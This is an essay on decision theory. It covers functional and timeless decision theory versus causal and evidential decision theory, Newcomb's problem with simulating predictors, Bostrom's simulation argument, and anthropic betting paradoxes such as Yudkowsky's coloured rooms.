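The theory therefore needs a standard for when two physical processes compute the same function, but not an account of persons. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) says that an agent should treat different implementations of one mathematical function as having identical results, even in the alternatives she imagines. To do that, she has to know which processes implement which functions, and how hard that is depends on how the predictor works.

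Even with **an exact copy**, the agent has to judge whether the two are computing the same thing. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has its inputs built in and so has only one output. An exact copy of the agent runs the same algorithm, but it carries out the same computation only if it gets the same inputs. That is why the experimenters copied Andy's surroundings too, and why Yudkowsky has them play both Andys the same recording. He also replaces the random noise in neurons with numbers that a machine can reproduce. For readers who doubt that human thought could be reproducible, he suggests imagining another species whose thought is. If the copy's room has blue walls and Andy's has green ones, their inputs differ. We can still say that both compute the same function, but only if we describe the function in a way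 that leaves out the walls. This is harmless as long as the colour doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose the predictor has only a coarse model of the agent, covering her goals and roughly how she reasons. Her choice and the prediction are then less tightly linked, and how tightly depends on how accurate the predictor is about agents like her. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a forum post, points out that an imperfect predictor is unlikely to be equally good at predicting every algorithm. It might be right about 99% of people but do no better than chance with the few who reason as FDT recommends. For those few, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so under FDT the agent should take both boxes if she is one of them. A long record of success should reassure her only if some of the earlier players reasoned as she does.

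A predictor could also read the agent's program and prove what it returns without running it. The steps of the proof may look nothing like the agent's reasoning. The prediction still depends on the function the program computes, because a sound proof can conclude "two-box" only if that function returns "two-box". It is therefore enough that the function's output settles the prediction, even if the predictor doesn't carry out the same computation as the agent.

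Proofs cause a different difficulty when the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will conclude. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's post, says that simple formal versions of such theories fail on this problem, known as "Agent Simulates Predictor". The agent treats the prediction as a known fact and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this, so the closed box is empty.

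MacAskill imagines a predictor that uses only a statistical profile: Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the connection between prediction and choice as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

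### Should a Scot take one box?

Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English, and that 80% of Scots and 20% of the English take one box. If the predictor puts the million in the box for every Scot and for nobody else, it is right 80% of the time.

| What the agent knows | EDT: one box | EDT: two boxes | FDT: one box | FDT: two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not her nationality | $800,000 | $201,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
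| That she is Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| That she is English | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The two theories disagree only if the agent doesn't know her own nationality. Once she knows it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill's example is therefore weaker than it looks, since most people know their nationality. It would be stronger if the predictor relied on something the agent didn't know about herself, such as an obscure fact about her childhood.

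Several commenters accept that FDT recommends two-boxing here and think it should. One of them, Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, asks whether the predictor uses features that the agent controls by deciding. Leaving the $1,000 behind does not affect whether someone is Scottish. Demski similarly separates "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones and expects FDT to recommend one-boxing only in the functional ones.

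Demski adds that even a national statistic may depend a little on the agent's reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and it is part of why the agent and those Scots take two boxes. If her reasoning had come out the other way, theirs might have too. Whether this matters depends on the predictor. If the predictor fills the boxes of any nation in which most people one-box, a shift from 45% to 55% one-boxers would lead it to fill them, but a shift from 80% to 90% would change nothing.

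These replies are consistent, but they make it harder to defend one-boxing in the original problem. In the example, one-boxers win $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Anyone who thinks one should one-box simply because one-boxers end up rich has the same reason to one-box here. FDT's defenders have to answer that the averages are misleading, because a Scot who takes both boxes does better than a Scot who takes one. A causal theorist gives the same answer about the original problem. The defenders can accept that answer in the example and reject it in the original problem only if the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning in the original problem but not in the example. They therefore need a standard for this kind of dependence to argue for one-boxing at all.

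### Can a tiny change in the predictor flip the advice?

MacAskill's next objection starts from a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also, by some natural process, causes money to appear in the closed box. FDT treats the lesion like the gene in the chewing-gum case and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that somebody instead inspects the lesion and puts in the money if it marks the agent as a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing, although the only change is that the effect passes through another person. We can imagine a series of go-betweens who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, FDT's advice would have to switch, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much.

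Vaniver doubts that FDT would change its advice when somebody inspects the lesion, since the lesion still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. Vaniver and Demski also reply that sudden switches are normal in decision theory. If the price of one of two hotels gradually rises, at some point a traveller will switch to the other.

The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so the choice matters little. Let *d* be the amount by which returning "one-box" instead of "two-box" raises the probability that the closed box is full. One-boxing is then better by $1,000,000*d* − $1,000, which is zero when *d* is 0.001. If *d* rises smoothly along MacAskill's series, the advice switches at a point where the agent is almost indifferent. If a process either computes her function or doesn't, *d* could jump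 from 0 to nearly 1 in one small step, and one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse to almost $999,000 better. The agent could still make theFIXME change gradual by being unsure whether a predictor computes her function, but only if there is a fact about whether it does.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a process runs?

MacAskill thinks there is no such line. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it displays "−5" for 2 + 3. It might be adding the numbers and then negating the answer, or it might simply be adding, if a minus sign means "positive" in that country. MacAskill holds that no deeper fact about the machine settles which it is doing, because the algorithm it runs depends on how people interpret its symbols. If so, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT gives no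 definite advice even when the predictor simulates her.

One commenter replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that every output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. If the agent's simulation answers in French, she can compare the case where she says "one-box" and it says "une boîte" with the case where she says "two-box" and it says "deux boîtes". This seems a good answer to the calculator example, because the money depends on what the predictor's machinery physically does after each output. If the machinery fills the box whenever the simulation produces "une boîte", the box will be full however we label that output.

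The reply doesn't address another of MacAskill's worries. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match a great many processes to a great many algorithms. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, though the economy is plainly irrelevant to her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result. We could require that the match would also have held for inputs the process never received. A coincidental match with a few years of economic history would probably fail this test. The test rules out many accidental matches, but it doesn't show that there is only one acceptable standard for when a process runs an algorithm.

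Demski concedes that the problem is a big challenge but gives reasons not to abandon the theory over it. He thinks he needs facts about computation anyway, both for anthropic reasoning and because he believes that whether an organism suffers depends on which computations occur in it. This won't persuade someone who rejects a computational view of the mind. Such a person can still follow TDT, as the notes on scratch paper show, but needs another reason to believe there are facts about which function a process computes.

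Demski also suggests treating claims about what would follow from a different output as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. The agent would then use her own judgement of what her decision settles. Two agents who both follow FDT could therefore disagree about whether a given predictor depends on them without either being mistaken. Demski accepts that this extra indeterminacy is a drawback.

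But he doubts that causal decision theory has an easier task. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls both players than that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other.

### Schwarz's objection: whose output changes?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a shared function can connect an agent to too many people. On his reading, an FDT agent asks what would happen if FDT itself recommended something different, rather than what would happen if *she* chose differently. If FDT recommended something different, everyone who ever followed it in the same situation would have acted differently too.

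In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist than not. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that his life is worth 100 to him without children, 90 with children, and 0 if he never exists, and that there is a 50% chance that his father's decision came from the same function. According to CDT, he should remain childless, since 100 is more than 90. According to FDT, he should have children, since having them is worth 90 and remaining childless is worth only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Father and son are different people on every account of identity, and the son already knows that he exists.

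A commenter called artifax replies that no FDT agent could ever face this choice. If each generation existed only because the one before it had followed FDT and had children, the chain would have no beginning. Schwarz answers that he meant the connection between father and son to be likely, not certain, and the regress argument doesn't apply to that version. FDT's defenders can still reply that a real father, with different beliefs and in different circumstances, would hardly ever have computed the same function as his son. The theory would then give the strange advice less often, but its defenders would still have to accept that advice when the connection is as close as Schwarz stipulates.

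Schwarz also asks what stays fixed when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer in one problem. If its answers to other problems change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. FDT's formula helps prevent this by giving problems with different observations different nodes, but the agent's graph still has to specify whether those nodes are connected.

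Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this." That supposition isn't impossible, and it might still favour one-boxing, since the predictor responded to the kind of agent she was. But because it is about "I", she would have to decide whether it covers a copy of her, or the person the predictor studied years ago. Schwarz's alternative might therefore need an account of personal identity, which FDT doesn't need.

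### The person as a pattern

Soares holds the pattern view. He thinks that when two exact copies of someone are in identical surroundings, there is no further fact about which of them she really is. On this view, she can determine what happens light-years away because she is in both places and acts in both.

Soares's decision theory doesn't rely on the pattern view. The table of three accounts gave the same figures with that view as without it, and Soares also distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her that many other people may share. A predictor might easily tell that she would take one box but be unable to guess what picture she would draw. That predictor doesn't contain her whole pattern, so its model isn't her even on Soares's view, yet FDT still recommends one-boxing. Soares says that in such a case the algorithm he follows, rather than he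 himself, controls the earlier prediction.

The pattern view might help a causal theorist more. If the copy in the predictor's machine is the agent, then her own choice at 7 a.m. caused the box to be full or empty, and she may be able to justify one-boxing without appealing to logical dependence. But this works only if the predictor makes an exact copy, not if it uses a coarse model, a proof or notes on paper. The pattern view still faces MacAskill's question about algorithms, because a pattern theorist also has to say when two physical processes have the same pattern.

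## Does one-boxing require believing that you may be in a simulation?

A causal theorist who regards the predictor's copy as herself can say that her own earlier choice filled the box. A better-known argument for one-boxing also relies on a copy, but it works even if the copy is somebody else. If the predictor simulates the agent, and the simulation has the same thoughts and sees the same boxes, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice will cause it to be full or empty.

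In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that you can take one box and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past, because you may be in the predictor's simulation. The statistician Radford Neal made a similar suggestion in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

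The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* explains that neither choice affects anything earlier, because the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the real box and the real agent chooses afterwards. The agent doesn't know which of the two choices she is making, but she can still reason about causes and effects in the ordinary way. A commenter compares her to someone who knows that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

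### How confident does a causal theorist have to be?

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and fills the closed box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. Suppose also that the agent wants the real participant to get as much money as possible, whether she is that participant or the simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out the payoffs, which depend on whether the real participant or the simulated agent is choosing.

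| If the agent is | Taking one box instead of two changes the real participant's winnings by |
|---|---|
| The real participant | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | +$1,000,000 |

Let *q* be her credence that she is the simulation. Under CDT, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

*q* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *q*) × $1,000

which is positive whenever *q* is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the advantage is $499,500. Occasional errors barely matter. If hardware faults reverse the simulation's answer in 1% of runs, the threshold rises only to 1/981.

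Correctly predicted one-boxers end up $999,000 richer than correctly predicted two-boxers. Neal explains that the figure in his argument is only $499,500 because two people face the choice, and each contributes that much on average. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the underlying difference from TDT and FDT. In the simulation argument, the agent influences either the real choice or the prediction, whereas in TDT she influences both at once.

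The agent can have reason to take one box even if her credence that she is the simulation is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. One agent chooses on heads and two choose on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. The agent's credence that she is the simulation is therefore 1/3 if she reasons like Elga, and 1/4 if she keeps her credence in heads at 1/2. Both are far above 1/1001, so she takes one box either way.

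The anthropic rule makes a difference only if the predictor rarely simulates anyone. Let *s* be the probability that it does. A policy of one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by *s*, which is worth the $1,000 cost when *s* is above 0.1%. An agent who reasons like Elga has a credence of *s*/(1 + *s*) that she is the simulation, which reaches 1/1001, the threshold for taking one box, when *s* is 0.1%. An agent whose credence is instead *s*/2 doesn't take one box until *s* is about 0.2%. If *s* is 0.15%, she takes both boxes, even though beforehand she would have wanted to commit to taking one.

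### What else the argument needs

The simulation argument for one-boxing relies on three things that TDT doesn't:

- The predictor runs a simulation of the agent that has experiences.
- The agent has a credence about whether she is that simulation.
- The simulated agent cares about money that only the real participant will receive.

Aaronson argues that any reliable predictor must run a simulation. An agent could base her choice on anything about herself, such as whether a few words she remembers from summer camp have an odd number of letters in total, so a reliable predictor must be able to predict everything else about her too. A commenter, Wolfgang, objects that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes she takes, which might depend on a small part of her brain. He adds that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether each person knew it and accepted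 it. If the predictor did this instead of running a simulation, a causal theorist could not be the simulated agent, so she would have no reason to take one box.

Neal thinks that only a simulation could achieve an accuracy like 99.99%, but that a predictor could do moderately well by sorting people into categories. In one of his examples, 5% of people in one group take one box, as do 55% in another, and the first group makes up 80% of the population and the second 20%. By randomising some of its predictions, the predictor can be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This predictor simulates nobody, and Neal concludes that the agent should take both boxes. His defence of one-boxing therefore applies only to the most accurate predictors.

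The simulation also has to be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, roughly the view that anything that functions like a conscious mind is conscious. Someone who thinks simulations feel nothing can tell from her own experience that she isn't one, so her *q* is 0. Neal says she should then treat the simulation like a prediction from categories. TDT recommends one-boxing in this case as well, because an unconscious model can compute her function.

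Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her. They extend the idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which experimenters wake Theodora twice without letting her remember the first time. In one version, each of Theodora's two choices depends on Dorothea's as if Theodora had run three simulations of her sister and then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. With three imaginary simulations for each choice, there are six in total, plus the real Dorothea. Reasoning like Elga, Dorothea gives a probability of only 1/7 to being the real one.

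This gives CDT sensible recommendations in many more problems, but nobody in the story is simulated. The credence of 1/7 now makes up for a connection between the twins that CDT leaves out and that TDT represents directly as logical dependence. It no longer measures the chance that Dorothea is a simulation. The method also requires the other party's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each option. Nozick's original problem does not meet this condition, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises at all.

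Finally, the simulated agent has to care about the real one. If she doesn't, her choice matters to her only if she is real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail at this assumption. In a comment on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson says that the possibility of being the simulation should change the agent's behaviour but not her goals, which remain focused on the real participant.

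Neal considers it bizarre for a person and her simulation to be indifferent to each other, since they have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure which she is. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" would not care about her own future. That doesn't seem to follow. On the bodily account of identity, and on many psychological ones, tomorrow's self is the same person and a simulation in a machine isn't, so a selfish agent can care about her future self without caring about the simulation.

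Even if all three conditions hold, CDT doesn't always lead to one-boxing. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, when the agent may randomise. Suppose that each of the four agents takes one box with probability *p*. Any one of them has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and her choice changes the majority only if the other two simulations disagree. The advantage of one-boxing is then

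−1/4 × $1,000 + 3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

Neal finds that this is zero, and the choice stable, when *p* is about 0.99983. This is also the best policy to adopt in advance, and earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. But always taking both boxes is stable too, because when *p* is 0 the other simulations never disagree, and one-boxing loses $250 on average. A causal theorist who expects the others to take both boxes should therefore do the same, even though she is 75% confident that she is a simulation, and even though the real participant will then get only $1,000. An agent who follows TDT sets *p* for all four at once, and so chooses the better policy.

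### Why the credence drops out of TDT

Now let the TDT agent face a predictor that runs one perfect simulation. If she cares about the real participant's winnings, she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and *q* doesn't come into it. If she is selfish, she values only money that she herself will receive, and a simulation receives nothing. Her expected winnings are

one box: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

two boxes: (1 − *q*) × $1,000

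One-boxing is a thousand times better for every *q* below 1. If she is certain that she is the simulation, both options are worth nothing to her, so she is indifferent. With a less accurate predictor, the dollar amounts change, but the factor of 1 − *q* still multiplies both.

| What the agent cares about | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|
| The real participant's winnings | One box if *q* is above 1/1001 | One box for any *q* |
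| Only money she receives herself | Two boxes if *q* is below 1 | One box if *q* is below 1 |

One-boxing therefore doesn't require believing that you may be in a simulation, unless you also want to keep CDT. An agent who follows TDT and is certain that she isn't in a simulation (*q* = 0) still takes one box.

### When the simulation has something to lose

The credence cancels because the simulation gets nothing whichever option it chooses. Suppose instead that a simulated agent who takes one box suffers a loss worth *c* dollars to her. The selfish TDT agent now compares

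one box: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 − *q* × *c*

two boxes: (1 − *q*) × $1,000

She should take both boxes if *c* is greater than 999,000(1 − *q*)/*q*. The more confident she is that she is simulated, the smaller the loss needed to change her choice.

| Credence that she is the simulation | Loss above which she takes both boxes |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $999,000 |
| 9/10 | $111,000 |
| 99/100 | about $10,091 |
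| 999/1000 | $1,000 |

Only a loss that depends on the choice counts here. If the predictor deletes the simulation whatever the simulation chooses, deletion can't favour either option. In his lecture comment, Aaronson asks what would happen if the simulation's reward were the same as the real participant's, or the opposite. If it is the same, both versions of her want the million and *q* is again irrelevant. If it is the opposite, one-boxing leaves the simulation $999,000 worse off than two-boxing. An agent with a credence of 1/2 is then indifferent, which fits Aaronson's remark that she would be torn between the two.

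An unselfish agent can reach the same thresholds without using *q*. If there are *n* simulations and she cares about each of them as much as about the real participant, one-boxing gains $999,000 once and costs *c* in each simulation, so she should take both boxes if *c* is above $999,000/*n*. A selfish agent who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 has *q* = *n*/(*n* + 1), which gives the same threshold. TDT's rule is the same in all these cases, but to apply it the agent must now know who would suffer and how much she cares about them.

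### Who is looking at the money?

The simulation argument is stranger in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see whether the million is there. Neal points out that the usual description of the problem doesn't work for this version. If someone would take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box, no prediction about her can be right, and if she would do the reverse, either prediction will be right. To make the problem definite, we have to say whether the predictor tests what she would do on seeing a full box or on seeing an empty one.

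If the predictor tests the agent by simulating her, seeing the million doesn't prove that it is real, because the simulated agent may also see a million that is only part of the test. This weakens the usual reason for taking both boxes here, which is that the agent can see the money.

In each row of the next table, the predictor supplies the million only if the agent leaves the $1,000 behind during its test. The credences are for an agent who always leaves the $1,000, and the last column gives the policy that earns the most.

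| How the predictor tests her | On seeing a full box, her credence that she is the simulation | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| It simulates her seeing a full box | 1/2 | Leave the $1,000 if the box is full |
| It simulates her seeing an empty box | 0 | Take both if it is full, leave the $1,000 if it is empty |
| It tosses a coin to decide which of the two to simulate | 1/3 or 1/4 | Leave the $1,000 in both cases |
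| It proves what she would do on seeing a full box | 0 | Leave the $1,000 if the box is full |

In the first row, an agent who intends to take both boxes has even more reason to think she is simulated. If she takes both, the real participant will find an empty box, so only the simulation sees a full one. Under CDT she should leave the $1,000 if she cares about the real participant.

The second row leads to an odd but correct policy. An agent who sees an empty box and leaves the $1,000 can work out that she is the simulation. Leaving the money costs nobody anything, and the real participant gets $1,001,000. In the third row, the credence is 1/3 under SIA or the widest form of SSA, and 1/4 under the narrowest form. Either is high enough for a causal theorist who cares about the real participant to leave the $1,000.

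The fourth row separates the two routes to one-boxing. The predictor simulates nobody, so an agent who sees the million knows she is real, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking it along with the $1,000. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because the proof depends on what her function returns. FDT's advice also doesn't follow her credence about being in a simulation. When she sees a full box, FDT gives the same advice in the first and fourth rows, where her credences are 1/2 and 0, but opposite advice in the second and fourth, where her credence is 0 both times.

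### Bostrom's simulation argument

Until now the agent has suspected one predictor of simulating her for one purpose. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 concerns the possibility that somebody is simulating her whole world. Bostrom argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage go on to develop the ability to run large numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
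2. Almost none of the civilisations that develop this ability use it to run many such simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are living in simulations.

The reasoning is arithmetical. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that develop the ability, *g* the fraction of those that use it, and *N* the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs. If simulated histories contain about as many people as real ones, the simulated fraction of all people with such experiences is

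*fgN* / (*fgN* + 1)

If *f* and *g* are both 1% and *N* is a million, there are a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one, so about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous, so the simulated fraction is close to 1 unless *f* or *g* is close to zero. He then applies a principle of indifference: if you know what fraction of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and have no other information about whether you are, your credence that you are simulated should equal that fraction.

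Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, reduces the simulation argument's conclusion to two alternatives: the ratio of simulated to unsimulated beings of certain types is not high, or we are simulated. He considers versions of the argument that don't rely on empirical assumptions, for instance about the computing power of advanced civilisations, better than versions that do. One difficulty for the empirical versions is that we learned what computers can do by observing this world. If this world is a simulation, our observations may be a poor guide to the world that contains the simulators' computers.

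Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that simulated people can be conscious, some view about how many of them there are, and a rule for turning their numbers into a credence. TDT includes none of these. It covers how an agent should treat a second process that computes her function, but not whether anyone has built one. Someone can follow TDT and believe that only living brains are conscious, or that every civilisation destroys itself before it can simulate anybody. A causal theorist can accept that she is almost certainly simulated and still take both boxes, if the predictor in her simulated world bases its prediction on the categories she belongs to.

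### What would change if she were probably simulated?

Suppose a TDT agent accepts the third of Bostrom's claims and becomes 99% confident that her whole world is a simulation. This would usually change nothing in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor, the boxes and everything she could buy with the money are in the simulated world with her. She still compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Neal mentions the more troubling possibility that the agent exists only as a simulation within the game, with no real participant and no money at the end. That possibility reduces the expected value of both options in the same proportion.

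Her credence would matter if one option paid off only in an unsimulated world. Suppose she can have $100 now or $500 in fifty years, values the money equally whenever it arrives, and expects anyone simulating her world to switch it off before then. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × $500 to her, where *q* is now her credence that her whole world is simulated, so she should take the $100 if *q* is above 80%. A selfish causal theorist with the same credence would do the same. If the TDT agent instead cares equally about every instance of herself, she can again leave out *q* and count instances. Taking the money now gives each instance $100, while waiting gives $500 to only the unsimulated one, so she should take the $100 if she has more than four simulated instances.

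## What goes wrong if an agent controls all its copies and also updates on being one of them?

In the examples so far, an agent reached the same choice whether she counted her instances or used her credence about which one she was. An agent who does both can accept a bet that she would have wanted to refuse beforehand.

### Twenty rooms

Yudkowsky showed this in 2009 with a problem about coloured rooms. Experimenters put an agent to sleep and look up a binary digit of pi that she doesn't know, which serves as a coin toss. On heads, they create 18 copies of her in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, they create 2 in green and 18 in red. They then ask every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. If they all say yes, the experimenters do it.

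Suppose the agent wakes in a green room and cares about all the copies equally. If everyone in a green room says yes, the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails. The copies in green rooms have the same evidence and reason the same way, so under TDT she should choose as if she were setting the answer for all of them.

She also has evidence about the coin. On heads, 18 of the 20 copies see green, and on tails only 2 do. SIA and the widest form of SSA agree here, because there are 20 observers either way, and both raise her credence in heads to 90%. The value of saying yes is then

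after waking: 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

before the experiment: 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

She says yes, although the day before she would have paid up to $20 to stop herself.

An agent can change her mind in this way without caring about the other copies. A selfish agent would do so for an unsurprising reason: once she knows that her room is green, she is sure to receive $1. Yudkowsky at first suspected that the calculation miscounted the winnings of the other copies in green rooms, but then found that the conflict remains for an agent who cares only about paperclips. If a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, saying yes is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips after waking and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 beforehand. This agent is neither selfish nor altruistic, and the number of paperclips at stake doesn't depend on how many copies there are.

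### The same bet with marbles

A commenter called Psy-Kosh proposed a version of the problem without copying. Twenty people discuss their strategy, and then a coin toss selects one of two buckets, one with 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble without seeing the others' marbles, and everyone with a green marble votes on the bet. *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, a forum post, presents this as the same paradox in a non-anthropic setting.

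Suppose one of the twenty, Alice, draws a green marble. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, her credence in the mostly green bucket rises from 50% to 90%. If she assumes that everyone with a green marble will vote as she does, she calculates that voting yes gains the group an expected $5.60, though all twenty agreed beforehand that it would lose an expected $20.

The conflict therefore doesn't come from copying, or from treating one's own existence as evidence, because all twenty people would have existed anyway and each knows who she is. Giving up anthropic updates while keeping ordinary ones would not remove it either. In the rooms, the narrowest form of SSA leaves the probability of heads at 50%, because at least one copy sees green on either result, so the agent refuses the bet. But with the twenty people, "Alice drew green" is an ordinary fact about the world, much more probable on heads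 than on tails, so even this form of SSA raises the probability of heads to 90%.

Not everyone accepts that the marble version is free of anthropics. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* discusses a variant in which ten people want to raise money for a charity. On heads the experimenter makes one of them a decider, and on tails nine. If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. The expected value of "yea" is $550 beforehand, but a decider who updates to a 90% probability of tails values it at $910. One participant argues that this is still an anthropic problem, because to a decision theorist, learning that you aren't a decider is equivalent to dying. That fairly describes what the two kinds of case share, but even on this view the conflict can arise without anyone being copied or failing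 to exist.

### Where the evidence enters twice

Radford Neal says in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* that Alice's 90% is correct, and that denying it means abandoning standard probability theory. He adds that if she could cheat by forcing everyone with a green marble to say yes, she would be right to do so, with an expected gain of $5.60.

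We can check Neal's claim against the prior plan. Suppose only Alice has this power, nobody would say yes without it, and she uses it only if she draws green. The next table compares this case with a group in which everyone with a green marble says yes.

| Situation | Chance beforehand | Payoff if the bet goes ahead | Does it, if only Alice controls it? | Does it, if all who draw green say yes? |
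|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Alice draws green | 9/20 | +$12 | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, Alice draws red | 1/20 | +$12 | No | Yes |
| Tails, Alice draws green | 1/20 | −$52 | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, Alice draws red | 9/20 | −$52 | No | Yes |
| Expected value beforehand | | | +$2.80 | −$20 |

If only Alice controls the bet, she should say yes on seeing green, whether she plans beforehand or calculates after updating. When the coin lands tails, she usually draws red, so there is no bet and she loses nothing. If everyone who draws green chooses as she does, the bet goes ahead even when she draws red, because somebody else has drawn green. Her calculation after seeing green leaves out the cases where she draws red, although the same policy leads to bets in those cases too.

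In general, suppose a world has prior probability P, contains *n* people who must decide, and yields a total payoff V if they all say yes. The value of the prior plan is the sum of P × V over the worlds. An agent who updates as Alice does weights each world by P × *n*, since she is more likely to be a decider where there are more of them. If she then credits herself with the whole payoff V, she sums P × *n* × V instead. The extra *n* makes heads count nine times as much as tails.

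Neal blames the assumption that everyone decides alike. A causal theorist treats the other votes as given. If she expects the others to refuse, as agreed, her vote changes nothing, and she has no reason to abandon the plan. If she expects each of them to say yes with 99% probability, voting yes is worth $3.96, and it stays worthwhile while that probability is above about 95.5%. So she can hold the 90% credence and stick to the plan, but she would also join a group that was going to say yes, even though that group would lose $20 on average.

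Neal points out that real people may well vote differently from one another, and that only something like identical computer programs would guarantee agreement. This is a good reply if the twenty people with marbles are strangers. A TDT agent who thought their reasoning was unconnected with hers would treat their votes as given too. But the agents in the rooms are exact copies with the same evidence, so a TDT agent can't treat their answers as independent of her own.

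### Christiano's calculator

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also discusses a second example from the researcher Paul Christiano. An agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, reports that the statement is true. Somebody then offers her a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. With 99% confidence in the statement, she should value the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and refuse.

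Now suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her, each with the same statement, a calculator and the offer of a bet if the calculator reports "true". She cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose $1,000 each. She updates to 99% and assumes that every copy with her reading will choose as she does, so she values accepting at

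0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

and takes the bet. Before the calculators gave their answers, the same policy was worth about −$4.50N. The reading has raised the odds of truth to 99 to 1, and then the number of copies who share it has multiplied the stakes by another 99 to 1. She bets as though the odds were 9,801 to 1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.99%.

Christiano uses the example against EDT, but a TDT agent who updates gets the same figures, because she also chooses for every copy with that reading. The result depends on her caring about the copies' winnings. If she cared only about her own, the figure would again be −$9.01.

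### Dividing the responsibility

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each decider should take credit for only a share of the result. In the paperclip case, an agent in a green room is one of 18 deciders on heads and one of 2 on tails. She is therefore responsible for 1/18 of the paperclip created and 1/2 of the three destroyed. Saying yes is then worth

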